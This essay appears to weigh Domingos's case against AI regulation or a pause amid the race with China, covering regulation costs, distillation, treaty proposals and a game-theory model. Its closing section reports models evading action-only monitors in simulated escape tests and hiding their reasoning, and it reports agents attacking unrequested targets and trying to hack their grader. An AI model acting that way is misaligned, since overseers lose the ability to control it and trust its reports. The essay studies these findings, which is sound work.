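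But China can do nearly all of this at home without leading the world in AI. Facial recognition and police databases are older than today's chatbots, and the people of Xinjiang would not be freer if American models were two years ahead instead of eight months. For a Chinese lead to harm other countries, China would have to use its power abroad, for instance through espionage, military force or exports. There is some evidence of exports. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition, especially when they faced unrest. Predicting how much further China would go if it were ahead requires judging its government's intentions, and Domingos gives little evidence about them.

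Another objection is that concentrated AI power would be dangerous in American hands too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the industry is spending heavily on elections. Domingos's worry that a computer, unlike a soldier, will not refuse an order applies to the American government as much as to China's. America does have elections, courts and a free press to check abuses. A leak in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the programme two years later. But it had run in secret for more than a decade, and the public learned of it because an insider chose to disclose it.

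An American lead is probably still safer than a Chinese one, as long as those checks keep working. AI could weaken them by replacing the officials, soldiers and engineers who might refuse an order or expose it. Domingos's proposal to have government AIs monitor the technology companies would restrain them, but it would also give more power to whoever runs the government.

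## Whether regulation or a pause would cost America its lead

Almost any rule slows developers a little, so the fourth step of Domingos's argument is true in a weak sense. But the delay supports his conclusion only if it is large compared with America's lead of roughly eight months. The people who have tried to estimate the delay are responding to the China argument in general, not to Domingos specifically.

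### What safety regulation costs

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) says in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of the main safety bills of 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These bills require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if so.

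Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He guesses that a large company would pay $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of the training cost. He adds another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expects to be demanded next. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, that sets America back by three to six days.

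Rohit Krishnan (2025), in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's premises but thinks Alexander overlooks the main burden of regulation, which he calls coordination friction. Other people have to wait for testers and lawyers, so the whole company tries fewer ideas each month. Krishnan counts about 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees in its legal department, or 2.5 percent, but thinks the department strains the business by far more than that. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

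The Facebook example is an impression, and Krishnan grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. But Alexander's 1 percent is also only an estimate, and he says he could be wrong by a factor of ten.

If safety regulation slowed American developers by 2 percent for two years, their eight-month lead would shrink by about half a month. A 20 percent slowdown over the same period would shrink it by nearly five months, and a slowdown of one third would eliminate it. A six-month unilateral pause would shorten it by six months. Krishnan's objection is a good reason to watch how rules pile up, but he has not shown that the current safety bills would slow developers by anything close to 20 percent. He himself supports some of what the bills contain, including whistleblower protection and testing models before release.

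Alexander thinks chips matter much more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China advanced Nvidia chips openly could cut America's advantage to about two to one.

He is also much more worried about rules on the use of AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions would have to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law may put small organisations off using AI at all, and he thinks China could win on adoption. Domingos said in 2023 that society should regulate specific applications and leave AI itself alone. If Alexander is right, the rules Domingos favoured are more likely to help China than rules on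 AI itself.

### How distillation changes the arithmetic

Subtracting months in this way assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's, which is doubtful because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies used proxies to get around geographic restrictions. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development times.

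China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Both sides have an interest in their version. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models. An American official told them that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

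If half of China's progress comes from distillation, Chinese companies would still gain close to the full six months during a six-month American pause, because they could go on copying the stronger American models on the market. In a longer pause, China would draw level after eight months and have little left to copy, so its progress would slow to half speed. After a 24-month pause it would be eight months ahead, rather than the 16 that simple subtraction gives. That would still be a serious loss for America.

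Distillation also reduces what America gains by hurrying, because China gets part of each advance. Alexander argues that safety rules could even protect the lead, because SB 53 makes companies report how they secure their unreleased models against theft. Krishnan answers that labs already guard models worth billions, and that theft does not seem to drive Chinese progress. Better protection of model files would not stop distillation, which works through ordinary access to the product. Requiring companies to verify who their customers are might do more to prevent it.

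Subtracting the length of a delay from America's lead also assumes that every month is equally valuable, which is wrong if AI is speeding up its own development. In that case, a unilateral pause is more dangerous, but the case for rules that delay development by a few days hardly changes.

### China's own rules

Domingos's fifth step is that China would not slow down if America did. China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than America. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes binding rules from July 2023 that require companies to register algorithms, pass security assessments and censor their chatbots. Regulators delayed the release of Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they assessed it. That is about as long as the pause requested in the 2023 open letter, though the delay did not stop Baidu's research.

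Beijing has also relaxed rules to help its companies. The final version of the 2023 measures dropped a plan to license every system in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, calls China's rules "strategically lenient".

China's AI rules mainly concern what chatbots tell the public. They apply to services offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model for internal use without falling under them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons, but it is not binding. China's record shows that its developers work under some restraint. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would limit how capable its AI becomes, since censorship protects the party's power, whereas limiting capability might reduce that power.

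### What a coordinated pause would require

Most people who want a pause do not want America to stop alone. PauseAI, which Alexander considers the most extreme such organisation, mainly asks for an enforced treaty that China must also sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, have drafted an agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to current, safe applications.

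Anthropic's chief executive proposes something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow the growth of capabilities without halting it, and sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
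2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei partly agrees with Domingos about the past. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models by studying the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Domingos's objection that current AI was too limited to justify alarm may have been right when he made it, but it is much less convincing now.

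Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work without giving up America's lead, but a year is longer than that lead. If only the democracies stopped for a year, China would end up about four months ahead, by simple subtraction. Amodei wants to slow down rather than stop, which would give up less of the lead, and he also wants to deny China advanced chips. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), by December he was backing a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore shares Domingos's objection to a unilateral pause, but concludes that America should negotiate.

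Beijing's first response was hostile. Stan reported that its commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. He has a point, because a freeze would lock China into second place, and cutting off its chips beforehand would leave it further behind. But a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from a freeze, so chip controls might also make Beijing more willing to negotiate one.

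The American and Chinese governments talk to each other about AI. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

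These talks make some agreement on incidents or weapons more plausible, but promising to keep AI under human control is very different from promising to stop training it. Abiri writes that Washington has rejected a global pause because authoritarian competitors would ignore it, and that Beijing opposes any framework that might contain China's AI development. Domingos may well be right that China would refuse a pause, but America would probably refuse too, partly because each government expects the other to.

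Any agreement would also need verification, which Scher and colleagues treat as central because the parties do not trust each other. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and satellites can see the buildings that house the chips. But Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's capacity and of China's smuggled chips are too rough to police a limit, so verification would also need either inspectors inside the buildings or chips whose location both sides can check.

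The falling cost of training is a harder problem. By Abiri's figures, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. At that rate, a limit on compute that catches every dangerous project today would miss many of them two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that makes training cheaper, and research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

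### Whether deregulation makes America safer

Abiri rejects the idea that America must choose between safety regulation and security. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down enough to matter, and getting ahead brings more security than light oversight takes away.

His evidence on the first assumption is weaker than he thinks. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent in about a year, but such percentages understate how many months Chinese models are behind. On the burden of rules, he points to companies that found a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency helpful, but companies may feel differently about rules with penalties.

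His argument about security is stronger. He argues that without safety regulation, models will soon make propaganda and cyberattacks easier, later help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI that nobody can control. If every country removes its safeguards to keep up, all of them become more vulnerable. Domingos's comparison of dangers leaves out this kind of harm, which an American company could cause to Americans even while America was ahead.

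But the rapid spread of AI that Abiri stresses limits what American rules can do alone. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on an American model may therefore give only a few months' protection before anyone can download a similarly capable model. Those months are useful if people use them to fix security flaws in software. Some measures Abiri wants, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would work no matter which country's model a terrorist used.

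### How much depends on the size of the risk

A simple model shows why people who agree about China can still disagree about a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a country that races gains 1 point from earlier cures and economic growth. If the other country holds back, the one that races gains 3 more points and the other loses 3. America's result comes first in each cell.

If existential risk is negligible, as Domingos holds, the results are:

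| | China races | China restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| **America races** | 1, 1 | 4, −3 |
| **America restrains itself** | −3, 4 | 0, 0 |

America does better by racing than by holding back, whatever China does. Both countries also do better if both race than if both hold back, so even a treaty that everyone obeyed would be a mistake.

Now suppose that the risk is serious, and that each country that races imposes an expected loss of 3 points on both, since a catastrophe would not stop at a border:

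| | China races | China restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| **America races** | −5, −5 | 1, −6 |
| **America restrains itself** | −6, 1 | 0, 0 |

America and China each still do slightly better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, they end up at −5 each, when an agreement could have given them 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and most advocates of a coordinated pause believe the two countries are in one.

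The result depends on *r*, the expected loss that each racing country imposes on both countries. If both race, each gets 1 − 2*r*, so a coordinated pause is better once *r* is above 0.5. A country benefits from pausing alone only when *r* is above 4. When *r* is between 0.5 and 4, Domingos is right to object to a unilateral pause but wrong to object to a coordinated one.

Krishnan thinks the prize also depends on how powerful AI becomes. With ordinary AI, he says, losing the race would make America like Europe, whereas with godlike AI "losing is forever". If so, the 3 points for being ahead should grow along with *r*, which makes it harder to justify stopping alone. An agreement would still become worthwhile at 0.5, but cheating would be more tempting, so the agreement would need stricter verification.

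In the model, the China argument matters most to people who reject Domingos's view of the risk. With *r* at 3, America should hold back if it has no rival, and only the fear of China makes racing the better choice. But those people can answer the argument by seeking an agreement.

### Whether checking AI is easy

Domingos is confident about that risk largely because he believes people can control an AI by checking its work. "Solving AI problems is exponentially hard, but checking the solutions is easy," he says in Chace's write-up, *Pedro Domingos*.

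This is true when a machine proposes a selection from the sixty numbers in the earlier example. But if it reports that no selection adds up to the total, nobody knows a short way to check that in general. Many safety questions have this second form. A single successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but to show that it has none, a tester must rule out every possible attack. A claim that an AI agent will never do something harmful is even harder to check, because it covers situations nobody has thought of.

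Companies often use one AI to watch another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This comes close to the constant checking for violations that Domingos recommends. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked for AISI how well this monitoring works in tests of leading models before release. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

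According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

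In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. They found that models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that later stages of training can make models better at controlling what they write, though they call their measures of these abilities imperfect.

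Domingos could reply that people should judge an AI's results, not its reasoning. That works for a mathematical proof, which people can check before they use it. But an agent acts while it works, and some of its actions may do damage before anyone has checked them. Checks are also reliable only if the agents can't tamper with them. In the OpenAI incident that Amodei describes, the agents tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

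None of this proves that people will lose control of AI. Amodei says the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and AISI's researchers measured a decline in monitoring, not a collapse. But specialists find controlling AI increasingly difficult, so it is wrong to call it "easy".
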